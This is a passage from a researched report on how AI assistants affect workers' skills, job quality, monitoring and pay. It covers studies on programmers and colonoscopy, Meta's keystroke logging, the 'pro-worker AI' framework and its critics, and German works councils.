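| Kept asking it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
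| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

People who asked the AI only about concepts learned about as much as those without AI. These groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own approach, so the more curious or capable ones may have asked better questions. The comparison between people with and without an assistant is sounder because the researchers decided at random who got one, but it covers only one library and a quiz taken immediately afterwards.

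*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar experiment with logic puzzles. Participants solved some puzzles alone, then some with AI help available on request, then more alone. When help cost less, people asked for it more often, and those who had asked for it did worse when they later worked without it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a site where programmers practise and compete. Signs that AI was replacing practice were associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those who had qualified for the top international contests. Neither result proves that the help caused the difference, because weaker or less motivated people may rely on AI more.

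Workers can also learn from an assistant. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that when the customer support tool in their study stopped working for a while, agents who had been using it still handled chats faster than before the company introduced it. They had probably learned from the tool because they had to judge each suggestion before using it.

How much people learn therefore depends on whether they still have to think about the problem. A typical assistant makes it easy not to, because it gives the full answer when asked. Employers make this worse when they leave staff no time to work through the problem themselves. Shen and Tamkin told all their participants to finish as fast as they could, and many junior employees will have heard the same instruction at work.

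*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) acknowledges that nobody has proved a loss of learning on a large scale. It explains that AI companies' usage records show what people produce with AI, but not what they could do without it. Experiments can measure what people can do without AI, but only in small groups.

### Did doctors lose skill?

The best-known evidence that experienced people lose skills after AI is introduced comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The AI used there is software that marks possible growths on the screen, not an assistant like ChatGPT. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres, comparing examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The share of these examinations in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth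 that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent.

The centres were still using AI for other patients, although news reports often describe the fall as the effect of taking AI away. The study was also not randomised. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, points out that the season or a different mix of patients could explain some of the fall.

In a Norwegian trial that did take the software away, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies and recorded how often the doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*).

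| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped only the less experienced doctors. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's results after the software was removed differed significantly from its results before AI. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may disappear when doctors stop using the software. But their trial is too small to rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error allows a fall from 28 to about 23 percent. The less experienced doctors also had about 17 months between the first and last phases, and might have been expected to improve in that time even without the software.

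If the Polish result is real, the tool probably caused it. The doctors may have got into the habit of looking less carefully, without being told to, after working with software that highlighted things for them.

### Jobs that need less skill

A job can also come to require less skill even if the worker's own skills don't decline. In January 2026, Anthropic estimated this effect by hypothetically removing from each job the tasks that people bring to Claude. O\*NET does not list the education each task requires, so Anthropic trained a model to predict it from the task's description. The predictions average 13.2 years of schooling for tasks across the US economy and 14.4 years for tasks that people bring to Claude. Removing those tasks would therefore leave work that requires less education on average.

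The effect of automation differs between jobs. Travel agents would no longer plan and price trips, and would be left printing tickets and collecting payments. Property managers would no longer keep records or compare rents but would still negotiate and meet with boards, so their work would become more demanding.

The estimate assumes that the tasks disappear from the job, but in about half of Claude chats a person is still doing the work with Claude's help. Years of schooling are a poor measure of skill, too. Connecting wires to a circuit breaker counts as low-education work, though few people would want an untrained person to do it. AI's abilities determine which tasks travel agents can hand over, but their employer decides how they use the time saved. If they no longer spend hours on standard itineraries, the employer could have them plan more complicated trips instead of sending them to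 the payment desk.

### Monitoring, targets and training data

Employers monitored staff long before they had AI assistants. *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (Bussewitz, 2026) describes a pharmacist whose managers tracked her appointments and told her to spend less time with patients. Privacy International's *WFH* found that Microsoft's Office 365 had features that could give employers access to all of an employee's messages and activity without the employee knowing.

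AI assistants add to this by creating a new kind of record, because people ask an assistant things they might not ask a manager, such as how to do a task they are supposed to know already. AI also makes such records easier to use. No manager has time to read thousands of chats, but an AI system can summarise them by employee. Wilneida Negrón of Coworker, a nonprofit that helps workers organise, told Bussewitz that employers can now build "dossiers" to punish workers or try to predict their behaviour. It is unclear how often managers use assistants' logs in this way.

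In April 2026 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced a tool called the Model Capability Initiative, which would log employees' keystrokes and mouse clicks to train AI. Meta said that AI agents need real examples of how people use computers, and that it would not use the data for anything else (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*). More than 1,500 people signed a petition against the tool. By early June, Meta was letting employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption.

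Later that month Meta paused the whole programme because of security concerns, according to *Meta investigates security concerns of internal mouse-tracking tech used to track employees* (Fadilpašić, 2026). *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that an internal leak had exposed the collected data across the company. Meta's assurance about how it would use the data therefore did not protect employees from having it exposed to colleagues. The case also gives some support to workers' fear that they are training their own replacements, because Meta wanted agents that could do everyday computer tasks. However, there is no evidence that anyone lost a job because of the recordings.

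Meta's employees won concessions partly because many have skills other companies want. Negrón says employers often try the most intrusive monitoring first on the workers with the least power, who would find it harder to object.

Some employers also measure how much staff use AI. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of the online shopping company Shopify, told employees that using AI was now a basic expectation and that performance reviews would include questions about it. This can push reluctant staff to try a useful tool, but a usage target rewards employees for making more requests, whether or not they help, and an employee can meet it by sending colleagues more workslop. There is little good research on such targets. The harm from output targets is clearer. Newman and colleagues cite a company that told its developers to double their output with AI. The amount of code to review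 also doubled, and AI took over most of the checking from people.

Monitoring is mostly a management decision. An assistant has to store some of a conversation to continue it, and a firm may need logs to investigate a security breach, but neither purpose requires a manager to read the records or use them in a performance review.

### Is the remaining work better or worse?

Workers who save time with AI tend to be slightly more satisfied with their jobs. Suh and Oh asked users how AI had changed their job satisfaction, on a scale from −5 to 5. Each percent of working time saved was associated with an increase of 0.039 points, whether or not the person produced more. At the average saving of 3.8 percent, the increase is about 0.15 points, which is very small. People who like AI may also overestimate the time it saves them. The share of time workers spent on tasks they found fulfilling rose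 in some occupations and fell in others.

The customer support study offers stronger evidence of improvement because it compared agents with and without the tool. Customers were more polite to agents who had the tool and asked to speak to a manager less often. By helping agents give better answers, the tool made a real difference to the job of people who answer complaints all day.

Software developers report both gains and losses. Besides the shift towards design, 31 percent told Newman and colleagues that authors now take criticism of their code less personally, while 12 percent disagreed. Interviewees suggested that authors feel less ownership of code an AI wrote, so criticism may hurt less because they care less about the work. Half of the developers said reviewing code had become less useful for learning new ways to program. An experienced reviewer who used to train younger engineers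 by commenting on their code said "I'm just a pass through back to these LLMs", because the engineers now give the comments to an AI assistant.

There is less evidence on autonomy. The employees in Ye's study gained freedom because they could attempt work that had been beyond them, and they had chosen to do it. Employees don't have that choice when a manager gives the interesting part of their job to an agent. People also differ on which part is interesting. Some developers are glad to stop writing routine code, while others took the job because they like writing it.

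## Which ways of using AI make workers more valuable?

An AI assistant tends to make workers more valuable when it lets them do things that few people could do before, and less valuable when it lets almost anyone do their job. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), three economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, make this argument in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*. They call AI "pro-worker" if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do.

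In their account, expertise raises pay only if the work requires it and few people have it. A school crossing guard and an air traffic controller both prevent collisions, but in the United States the guard typically earns around $40,000 a year and the controller about $145,000. Almost any adult can learn the guard's job in one to three days, while a controller needs years of training.

### Five kinds of technology

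Acemoglu and colleagues sort technologies by what they do to the demand for expertise.

| Kind | What it does | Example | Value of workers' expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | Makes workers better at tasks they already do | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | May rise or fall |
| Capital-augmenting | Makes a machine better at its existing task | A lighter, faster cable stripper | May rise or fall |
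| Automating | Moves a task from workers to a machine | A robot that installs cable | Falls |
| Expertise-levelling | Lets less expert workers do an expert's task | A device that reads blood oxygen without a blood test | Rises for newcomers, may fall for experts |
| New task-creating | Creates work that requires new expertise | Computer networks and fibre optics in buildings | Rises |

Faster tools may raise or lower pay, for the same reason that the translation agency might hire or dismiss people. If electricians install cable twice as fast but the price of installing it falls by more than half, each of them earns less.

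Automation lowers the value of the expertise it replaces, so its effect on workers depends on which tasks it takes over. Hollywood screenwriters welcomed word processors, which saved them typing, but went on strike in 2023 partly over AI that could write stories, which is the work studios pay them for.

The three economists consider only the creation of new tasks unambiguously good for workers, because new tasks create demand for knowledge that hardly anyone has yet. They cite an estimate that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 worked in specialties that did not exist in 1940. For example, "data scientist" became a job title in 2008, and by 2024 the United States had 246,000 data scientists, with median pay of $113,000.

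"Unambiguously" is too strong, though. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehouses and delivery, and these jobs paid little because people could learn them quickly. Acemoglu and colleagues classify them as closer to "more work" than "new work", and excluding such jobs from "new work" makes their claim partly true by definition. New work also doesn't necessarily go to the people who lost the old work. After 1980, automation mostly displaced factory and clerical workers, while much of the new work was in professional and managerial jobs that often require a degree.

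In the interview *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (Conversations with Tyler, 2026), the economist Tyler Cowen questioned whether automation has hurt workers at all. Wages have risen through two centuries of automation, and Cowen said labour's share of US income has fallen by only two percentage points once pay in stock is included. Acemoglu replied that wages grew because new tasks appeared alongside automation. Where robots spread quickly and no new tasks appeared, as in welding and painting, the affected workers' wages fell.

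### Three tools for the same mechanic

Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate their argument with aircraft mechanics, who need vocational training and federal certification and earned a median of $79,000 in 2024. They imagine three AI tools that an airline could buy to keep its planes flying.

The Aviation Maintenance Automator directs aircraft maintenance through cameras and sensors on a hard hat, so that "any kid with a screwdriver" can do it. Airlines would stop paying for training that the job no longer requires, so mechanics' pay would fall even if airlines hired more of them.

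Trained mechanics upload photographs, readings and notes to the AMT (aircraft mechanics and technicians) Assistant, which suggests tests, advises on regulations and fills in the paperwork. It also generates realistic faults for them to practise on, much as a flight simulator does for pilots. This helps mechanics handle rarer and more complex problems. But juniors can also use the tool to take on jobs that used to go to veterans, so the economists class it as partly expertise-levelling.

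AMT Liftoff retrains mechanics to maintain spacecraft. Few people do that work yet, so it competes with almost no existing workers. Even this advantage is temporary, since a later version could help the next group of trainees compete with the first.

The tools are invented, so they can't show that any real product has these effects. Empowerment Companion, a real tool, gives cleaners step-by-step guidance and checks the finished job by camera. Acemoglu and colleagues consider it potentially pro-worker. They do not say the same of Flex, the app Amazon uses to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers, although they suspect the technology is similar. They say they can't tell whether employers will eventually use Empowerment Companion as Amazon uses Flex. A buyer therefore can't judge a tool's effect on staff from its list of features.

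### Why firms may choose too little of it

Firms may not want such tools even if they raise productivity, partly because employees with hard-to-replace knowledge can bargain for a larger share of the profit. Suppose a team's work is worth $10 million a year and the team costs $6 million, leaving $4 million for the owners. Software that lets the firm use cheaper staff might reduce the value of the work to $9 million and the total cost to $4 million. The owners would gain $1 million although the business would produce less. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms aim automation at tasks where workers earn extra pay because of this bargaining power.

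Managers may also automate because it is simpler. Johnson told MIT Sloan, the business school where he teaches, that replacing people with machines is "the path of least resistance" and takes little imagination.

AI developers have their own reasons to focus on automation. Large software companies already know how to sell it, and start-ups build what those companies will buy. Many developers also aim for artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The usual tests encourage this focus by scoring AI systems working alone. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) proposes benchmarks that measure how much better people and AI perform together, to give developers a different target.

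The evidence that the market supplies too little pro-worker AI is thin. Acemoglu and colleagues say there are no authoritative estimates and rely on anecdotes. In the summary of the National Bureau of Economic Research version, they write only that market failures "may" lead to underinvestment. They also acknowledge that such tools may simply be less profitable.

They propose nine directions for policy. The last column matches each one to a problem they describe.

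| Policy direction | What it would involve | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Health care and education | Use public spending to create demand for tools that support staff | Developers expect customers to want automation |
| AI expertise in government | Set up an advisory AI division for federal agencies | None directly, but other policies depend on it |
| Research grants | Study how people and AI work well together | Such tools take years to develop |
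| Prizes | Let developers compete instead of building to a government specification | Public funding can protect weak ideas |
| Tax reform | Tax hiring and training no more than equipment and software | The tax code favours automation |
| Competition policy | Examine mergers and predatory pricing more strictly | Start-ups follow the dominant firms |
| Worker voice | Involve unions, and limit untested AI and intrusive monitoring | Workers have little influence over deployment |
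| Rights over expertise | Give workers more control over the use of their work as training data | Firms can copy expertise without paying for it |
| Looser licensing | Let nurse practitioners, for example, do more of what doctors do | Established professions keep newcomers out |

By October, Acemoglu was putting less weight on legislation. IANS's *AI discussion should focus on 'pro-worker' systems to avoid widening inequality* (2026) reports on a later paper in which he wrote that no single policy would be enough. He wanted a change of perspective, more corporate demand for pro-worker AI tools and demonstrations that they work.

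### Is "pro-worker" a clear category?

Gans thinks the definition contradicts itself. He argues that expertise is valuable because it is scarce, so a tool that spreads a capability to more workers should make that capability less valuable. He also points out that education is an expertise-levelling technology. Universal schooling reduced the premium for being able to read, yet people don't generally consider schools bad for workers.

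Acemoglu and colleagues can answer the first objection. A capability can become both more common and better paid if demand for it grows faster than the number of people who have it, as happened with data scientists. But then the classification depends on future demand, which a tool's designer can't know.

They can partly accept the point about schools, since they call levelling ambiguous rather than harmful, and their licensing proposal would encourage more of it. They could also reply that people who learn to read keep the skill when they change jobs, while a mechanic who only follows an assistant's instructions may leave without a new skill. A levelling tool that teaches is therefore much closer to education than one that supplies answers.

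Gans's objection about prediction is harder to answer. The paper's examples of pro-worker AI include a classroom tool that suggests how to group pupils and what to teach each group. Gans notes that it might instead let more people teach effectively, which would make it a levelling tool. Acemoglu said on Conversations with Tyler that he does not want a regulator to decide which AI is pro-worker. That avoids the worst version of the problem, but an official who awards a grant or a prize still needs a way to choose which tools to support.

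Tadepalli (2026), in *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI*, goes further and argues that the effect on workers depends on the economy, not the technology. Cash machines took over work from bank tellers but made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and still needed tellers. The iPhone made mobile banking possible, and branches then closed, even though the phone did not imitate tellers. Tadepalli is right that nobody could have predicted this by inspecting either device. But demand is easier for an individual employer to predict, since a bank that buys an AI assistant knows whether it also plans to close branches.

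Gans also objects that the nine policies are things the three MIT economists would like anyway, with no clear link to a market failure. This objection is fair for government expertise and licensing, but less so for tax and competition, where the economists do identify a bias towards automation. Tadepalli considers the policies that change incentives coherent but describes them as redistribution. The Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* similarly attributes slow wage growth to employers' power over workers, not to technology. These views are closer to the MIT economists' than they seem, because their example of the $10 million team is also about bargaining power.

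### When novices catch up with experts

The hardest case is a tool that helps beginners catch up with veterans, as the customer support tool did. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* describes a similar result from Noy and Zhang, who randomly gave some of 453 marketers and grant writers access to ChatGPT in 2023. Those who got it worked faster, wrote better and enjoyed the work more, and the less skilled writers benefited more.

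Suppose every firm in an industry adopts such a tool. Each firm has equal numbers of experienced and new staff, who produce 100 and 70 units a week and earn $10 per unit. The tool raises a new worker's output by 30 percent, to 91. Output then rises by a factor of 191/170, or about 1.124, and the price must fall for customers to buy it all. If pay follows the price and everyone keeps their job, pay per unit becomes

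$10 × 1.124^(−1/ε),

where ε is the demand elasticity.

| Demand elasticity | Experienced worker's weekly pay (before: $1,000) | New worker's weekly pay (before: $700) | Total for both (before: $1,700) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $792 | $721 | $1,513 |
| 1 | $890 | $810 | $1,700 |
| 2 | $943 | $859 | $1,802 |

Experienced workers lose in every row because they produce as much as before but earn less for each unit. New workers gain in every row, though they would lose if the elasticity were below about 0.44. Workers as a group gain only if the elasticity is above 1. The tool always narrows the pay gap between new and experienced workers, but sometimes mainly by lowering experienced workers' pay.

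Ride-hailing apps had a similar effect. Drivers no longer needed to know the city's streets. The number of American taxi and chauffeur drivers rose by around 60 percent between 2000 and 2018, while their average earnings fell relative to other workers'. Acemoglu and colleagues do not call the apps pro-worker, but acknowledge that newcomers now vastly outnumber the drivers who lost out. Whether the apps were good for workers depends on how much importance one gives to jobs for new drivers compared with lower pay for existing ones.

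An employer can reduce the loss to experienced workers by giving them harder work. At an elasticity of 1, they keep their old pay if they spend their time on tasks worth about 12 percent more than the routine work now pays. An employer could also pay staff for the records that train the tool. The best customer support agents, for example, have a reasonable claim to some of the gain.

The Stanford payroll data show that novices have become less attractive to hire in exposed occupations, although levelling should also have made them more attractive. A likely reason is that the same assistant can help a junior do a senior's work or help a senior do the work without a junior.

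### Four choices for an employer

MIT Sloan suggests that before an AI project begins, managers ask whether it will let employees do more valuable work and whether it will make their judgement more useful or less necessary. The answers depend largely on four decisions.

An employer must first choose which tasks to give to AI. The mechanics' example suggests starting with work that keeps people from using their expertise, such as paperwork, and leaving diagnosis to the mechanics. Staff can help identify these tasks, since the ones they want to give up are often not the easiest to automate. But automating such tasks can leave fewer jobs at higher pay, as with the accounting clerks, so the employer also needs more expert work for people to do.

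On a food delivery platform in China, a chatbot helped couriers with hearing impairments by taking over only the part of the job that had kept them from using their experience. Couriers there have to phone customers to get into buildings, and those with hearing impairments completed fewer orders and received more bad reviews than colleagues with similar experience. In 2024 the platform added the chatbot, which turns the courier's text into speech and the customer's speech into text. Chen and colleagues (2025), whose study Acemoglu and colleagues cite, found that the gap in reviews closed and that the couriers with hearing impairments then outperformed the others.

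The second decision is who has the final say. The electrical company Schneider Electric has a tool that analyses machinery data and drafts maintenance reports, which engineers can correct. Engineers reportedly finish these reports in half the time. That figure doesn't measure the value of their expertise, and there are no data on their wages.

The right to overrule an assistant is also of little use to workers who don't have time to exercise it. Developers swamped with code reviews already have this problem. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research in which some combinations of people and AI did worse than either alone. At least for important decisions, an employer could ask staff to record their own view before they see the assistant's answer, and check whether that improves the results.

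Third, the tool can explain its answers or only give them. In Shen and Tamkin's small experiment, programmers who asked for explanations along with the code learned more than those who had the assistant write everything, but the experiment did not study a deployment in a firm. Employers can measure the effect on their own staff by giving them a few ordinary tasks without the assistant every few months. The outage at the customer support company was an accidental test of this kind.

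### Keeping practice for juniors

The fourth decision is whether juniors still get to practise. Drafting and routine checking are often the first tasks a firm gives an AI assistant, and they are also how many juniors learn the job. A firm that hands over these tasks saves money immediately, but the resulting shortage of experienced staff takes years to appear.

A department with 40 experienced employees, 10 percent of whom leave each year, needs four replacements a year. If training takes four years and half the trainees leave before finishing, the department must hire eight juniors a year. If it stops hiring, the juniors already in training will replace those who leave for about four years. After three more years, it will have about 29 experienced employees left (40 × 0.9³).

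The department could then hire experienced people from elsewhere, so any one firm may find it sensible to stop training. But if its competitors have also stopped, there will be too few people to hire. Better assistants might make up for the shortage, though a firm that relies on this can't easily reverse the decision, because replacing the missing staff takes another four years.

Firms can use AI assistants and still give junior employees practice. A junior can attempt a task before the assistant does it, then compare the results. The firm can reserve some real cases for juniors, or have the assistant generate practice cases, as the imagined AMT Assistant does. It can also count teaching and review as part of senior employees' work. But in software, most developers surveyed feel that code review has become less like mentoring. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) finds that workers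 have few practical tools for dealing with the erosion of their expertise.

The small Norwegian colonoscopy trial of 2026 gives some reason to think that workers can use AI and still practise their skills. The less experienced doctors did no worse after the researchers removed the software than before they had it, perhaps because they still did the whole examination themselves while using it. Reading a report written by an AI assistant would have given them much less practice.

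### Will the distinction last?

The new tasks a technology creates help workers only if people do them. Electricians benefited from fibre optics because no machine could install the cables. If an AI assistant can learn a new office task as quickly as a person can, AI may do most of the new office tasks.

Acemoglu and colleagues think artificial general intelligence is distant and consider it foolish to plan as though it were certain. They also argue that a tool must be almost flawless to replace an expert but can make mistakes and still be useful to one. That holds for surgery but is less convincing for work that is quick to check, where an assistant whose reports are good enough 85 percent of the time can already save most of the hours. In July 2026, Acemoglu acknowledged that AI models had advanced faster than he expected in 2024. He still thought practical applications had developed slowly,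 and that agents made the future more uncertain.

Acemoglu also objects to companies marketing agents as replacements for people, which he calls "a losing proposition" in a comment reported by the MIT Stone Center. He wants developers to design agents that improve human capabilities. But an agent that completes a whole project can be pro-worker for the people who direct it and still replace others. If one engineer directs ten agents, that engineer's judgement affects far more work than before, and the engineer may earn more, but the firm may also need fewer engineers.

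As agents improve, the four choices will apply less to separate tasks and more to whole projects. Someone will still have to decide which projects are worth doing, recognise a bad result and answer for it. An employer can give these responsibilities to a few senior people or spread them more widely, for example by letting a junior run a small project with agents and defend the result to a colleague.

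The distinction may last longer outside offices. Acemoglu and colleagues suspect that pro-worker AI has more potential in jobs that don't require a degree, such as skilled trades and care work. An assistant can tell an electrician which part has probably failed, but until robots can do such work cheaply, the electrician still has to open the panel, confirm the fault and make the repair safely. The Automator's imaginary developers have the long-term goal of building such robots.

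## Does giving workers a say lead to better results?

Giving workers a say in new technology appears to protect a firm's existing employees without making the firm less likely to adopt the technology. The best evidence is about industrial robots in Germany, and there is much less on AI assistants. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Worker Voice and AI Adoption*, a research project running from November 2025 to September 2028, describes the subject as "largely unstudied".

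Most of the research is German because employees in Germany can elect a works council, a committee with legal rights to be informed, to be consulted and, on some matters, to refuse consent. Where management needs the council's consent, the two sides decide jointly, which Germans call co-determination. This gives workers much more power than consultation, since a manager who only has to consult the council can go ahead without its agreement.

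### How a say could help

Workers know things about their jobs that managers and software suppliers don't. A restaurant host, for example, could tell the buyer of a booking assistant that taking reservations also means phoning guests when a table comes free. If this knowledge matters, firms that ask their staff should get more useful systems and higher output.

Workers can also bargain over the gains. When an assistant saves time, the firm can cut staff, shorten hours or improve the product, and workers can push for the option they prefer. They would then do better even if the firm produced no more than before. But they need something to bargain with, such as a legal veto, a strong union or skills that are hard to replace.

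A more modest hope is that people resist a system less if they helped to shape it. They may also use it more willingly and openly. But acceptance alone is a poor measure of success, because a consultation that makes staff feel heard but changes nothing could also increase it.

### An experiment in three German factories

The OECD has tested whether consultation can produce a design that suits both employers and workers. *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (Milanez, 2025) reports a laboratory experiment in three German manufacturing firms. Workers took part in a simulation of algorithmic management software, which assigns and directs work. The researchers could alter the simulation in ways that affected both productivity and job quality.

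Workers, managers and works council representatives discussed the design and agreed on one. They judged that it kept the firm's productivity gains and improved the jobs.

A design that workers like better could plausibly be almost as productive, because some features they dislike add little to output. For example, software might tell each packer which order to fill next. Letting packers choose between two orders might take a few extra seconds and give them back some control over their day. A manager who had never packed an order might not think of offering that choice.

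The experiment therefore supports the claim that workers' knowledge can improve a design. It is weaker evidence on productivity, because the result rests on participants' opinions of a simulation. People also find it easier to agree about a simulation than about a real system that may eliminate some of their jobs. Milanez recommends repeating the experiment with more participants and in other industries and countries.

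### What works councils have won

Deutsche Telekom, the German telecommunications company, has one of the most far-reaching agreements on AI. Haipeter, Wannöffel and colleagues (2024), in *Human-centered AI through employee participation*, studied it through company documents and interviews with works council members. In October 2022, management and the group works council, which represents staff across the company, signed an "AI Manifesto". The company must tell employees when they are dealing with a learning machine, and it may not use AI to control their performance or behaviour or to analyse their emotions. Only a person may make decisions that significantly affect an employee, and employees can ask for a review if a system's conclusions affect them.

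The works council also developed a scale that sorts AI systems by the harm they could do to employees.

| Level | Type of system | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Little or no potential for harm | No separate rules |
| 2 | Reduces employees' freedom to make decisions | Management must disclose more and assess the risks |
| 3 and 4 | Could use sensors to detect and process employees' behaviour | The system needs approval in advance, or the company bans it |
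| 5 | Could monitor behaviour or performance, with consequences for pay | The works council rejects it unless an evaluation rules this out |

Telekom's works council used to negotiate a separate agreement for every new digital tool. Now one general agreement covers all IT systems, and the two sides negotiate only over systems that depart from it. Management describes each new system in a standard profile, which the works council checks. This saves the council time and lets management introduce most systems faster. Council members told Haipeter and colleagues that they had rarely needed their veto, and that when they did, it was often because of a misunderstanding. The veto may be rarely needed because management now proposes only acceptable systems, or because the council approves nearly everything.

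The works council won less on jobs. Management has to present its plans for digitalisation in advance, so the council gets an early warning of possible cuts. But the main terms that Haipeter and colleagues describe concern monitoring, personal rights and procedure, not staff numbers or how to divide the savings. It can even be hard to find out what AI has replaced, because the company's software automatically assigns people enough work to fill their time.

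Haipeter and colleagues cite studies that found the same pattern outside Telekom, in warehouses and factories that used wearable devices and digital assistance systems. Works councils there limited the use of data to monitor performance but accepted that the technology would save labour. Works councils do best on monitoring partly because German law requires their consent for technology that could be used to monitor workers. Doellgast, Wagner and O'Brady found that worker representatives also protected privacy and discretion in the contact centres of two similar telecommunications companies, one in Germany and one in Norway. The representatives drew on different sources of power in each country, so a German-style works council is probably not the only way to secure these protections.

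Telekom's works council has unusual advantages. Nearly 80 percent of the company's staff belong to a union, the state still owned almost 32 percent of the shares in 2022, and the council has its own IT committee. But resources don't explain everything. At the manufacturer Siemens, the works council had help from experts at IG Metall, the metalworkers' union. By 2023 it had secured data protection guidelines and "AI cards" describing what each application does, but it had no general agreement on AI and was still reacting to systems after the company had introduced them.

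IBM's German works council, by contrast, has had an agreement on AI since 2020. Council members, personnel managers and the company's IT specialists first attended workshops together to learn how the technology works. Both IBM and Telekom could build on earlier agreements about IT systems, which probably helped. HIIG's *Negotiating artificial intelligence at the company level* notes that the managers in charge of an AI project often work abroad and don't know the German rules, which is another common obstacle. IBM is an American company, so its agreement shows that this obstacle can be overcome.

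Smaller firms find it harder to give workers a say. In a union project called "Arbeit 2020", outside consultants and union officials held up to ten workshops at each of nearly 100 companies to help works councils deal with digitalisation. Only about 20 agreements resulted, and they mostly gave the councils a right to take part in later projects.

*Building Worker Voice and Power in AI Decisions* (*Work and Occupations*, 2026) examines when workers gain influence over AI by comparing works council initiatives in three German information and communications companies. Case studies are well suited to that question, but to learn whether workers or firms end up better off, researchers also need to know what would have happened without a works council.

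### Robots in plants with and without a works council

The closest thing to such a comparison concerns industrial robots. Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker (2025), in *Organized Labor Versus Robots*, used German employment records to follow production workers whose plants installed their first robots between 2015 and 2018. They matched each worker with a similar one at a plant in the same industry that had no robots. If the worker's plant had a works council, the comparison plant had one too. The sample covers 17,721 workers at 718 plants.

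They then compared how the matched workers' careers developed. The effect of a works council is a difference between two difference-in-differences estimates:

effect of a works council = (effect of robots in plants with a council) − (effect of robots in plants without one)

| After a plant installs robots | With a works council | Without a works council |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a worker stays at the plant | About 4 points higher | No clear change |
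| Chance of having a job anywhere, after three years | No change | About 1 point lower |
| Pay in routine manual jobs | Roughly unchanged | Lower |

Older workers benefited most from works councils. In plants without a works council, the share of workers aged 55 and over who had a job fell by about 3 percentage points within three years of the robots' arrival. Younger workers who left usually found other work. Works councils made no difference to average pay, but workers in routine manual jobs earned about 3.5 percent more with a council than they would have without one, because they avoided pay cuts.

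Works councils had this effect only where replacement workers were easy to find. Where labour was scarce, plants without a works council also kept their staff, because replacing them would have been expensive. If the same is true of AI, a say in the decision helps people most when they would struggle to find another job, as many in exposed occupations now do in the United States.

Plants with works councils also trained a larger share of their staff. In normal years, the gap between them and similar plants without a council was about 5 percentage points. It grew to about 15 points around the time the robots arrived, then shrank to 7. Employees may be more willing to learn skills useful only at one firm if they expect to stay there.

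The result for productivity is less certain. Before the robots arrived, output per worker was about 12 percent higher in plants with works councils than in those without, and afterwards it was about 30 percent higher. The gap may not have grown, because the margin of error around the 12 percent is wide enough to include 30 percent. Findeisen and colleagues suggest a possible reason for a wider gap, which is that a firm that has to consider its displaced workers will install only robots that bring large gains. To support this, they found that plants with works councils bought no more robots than other plants but a higher share of large, fenced-off ones, which tend to be more productive. They treat these comparisons between plants as descriptive.

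The results for jobs and pay are stronger, but they too assume that nothing else about plants with works councils protected their staff. That may be wrong, because these plants tend to be larger, more productive and better paying. The estimates held up when the researchers adjusted for plant size and for other investments made at the same time. The margins of error may be too small, because the researchers treated each matched pair of workers as separate evidence, although one event at a plant can affect hundreds of people.

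Robots also differ from AI assistants in ways that affect how much influence workers have. A robot arrives on a known date after months of planning, so employers have a clear time to consult staff. An assistant can gain new abilities through a software update. Staff may also already be using one without permission, and a works council can't negotiate over a tool that the employer doesn't know about. The German trade union confederation DGB (2026) reports that more than half of employees in Germany use AI at work, many of them through private accounts.

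### Do better firms simply consult more?

Research on AI itself relies mainly on surveys, where this problem is harder to avoid. *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace* (Krzywdzinski and Wotschack, 2026) draws on 2025 interviews with managers at 440 German companies and works council members at 233 of them. Of the works councils, 53 percent said they were involved when the company introduced new technology, but only 35 percent had a part in planning it, when most of the important choices are made.

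The 2024 survey found that employees accepted AI more readily where management involved the works council and the staff. Involvement may build trust, or firms with good relations between managers and staff may simply have more of both. Between the two surveys, the share of works councils that saw high acceptance of AI among employees rose from 28 to 40 percent, and the share of managers from 15 to 25 percent. The involvement of works councils hardly changed over that year, so it can't explain the increase. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack think people's growing experience with AI may be the reason.

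Every company in the survey had a works council, so the survey can't show what difference having one makes. But a works council doesn't always prevent job cuts. Of the companies that used AI and saw productivity gains, 40 percent had used some of those gains to reduce staff. More had used them to improve products (82 percent), reduce overtime (70 percent) or make work less intense (47 percent). These figures come from managers, who have a reason to emphasize the uses that staff will like.

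Many works councils also lack the knowledge to bargain well. Only 37 percent of council members at companies using AI said management had given them enough information to understand the systems, up from 25 percent a year earlier. Half the councils had done nothing to build expertise in AI, and 17 percent had used their right to hire an outside expert at the company's expense. The number of companies with a specific agreement on AI rose from 4 to 31, still a small minority.

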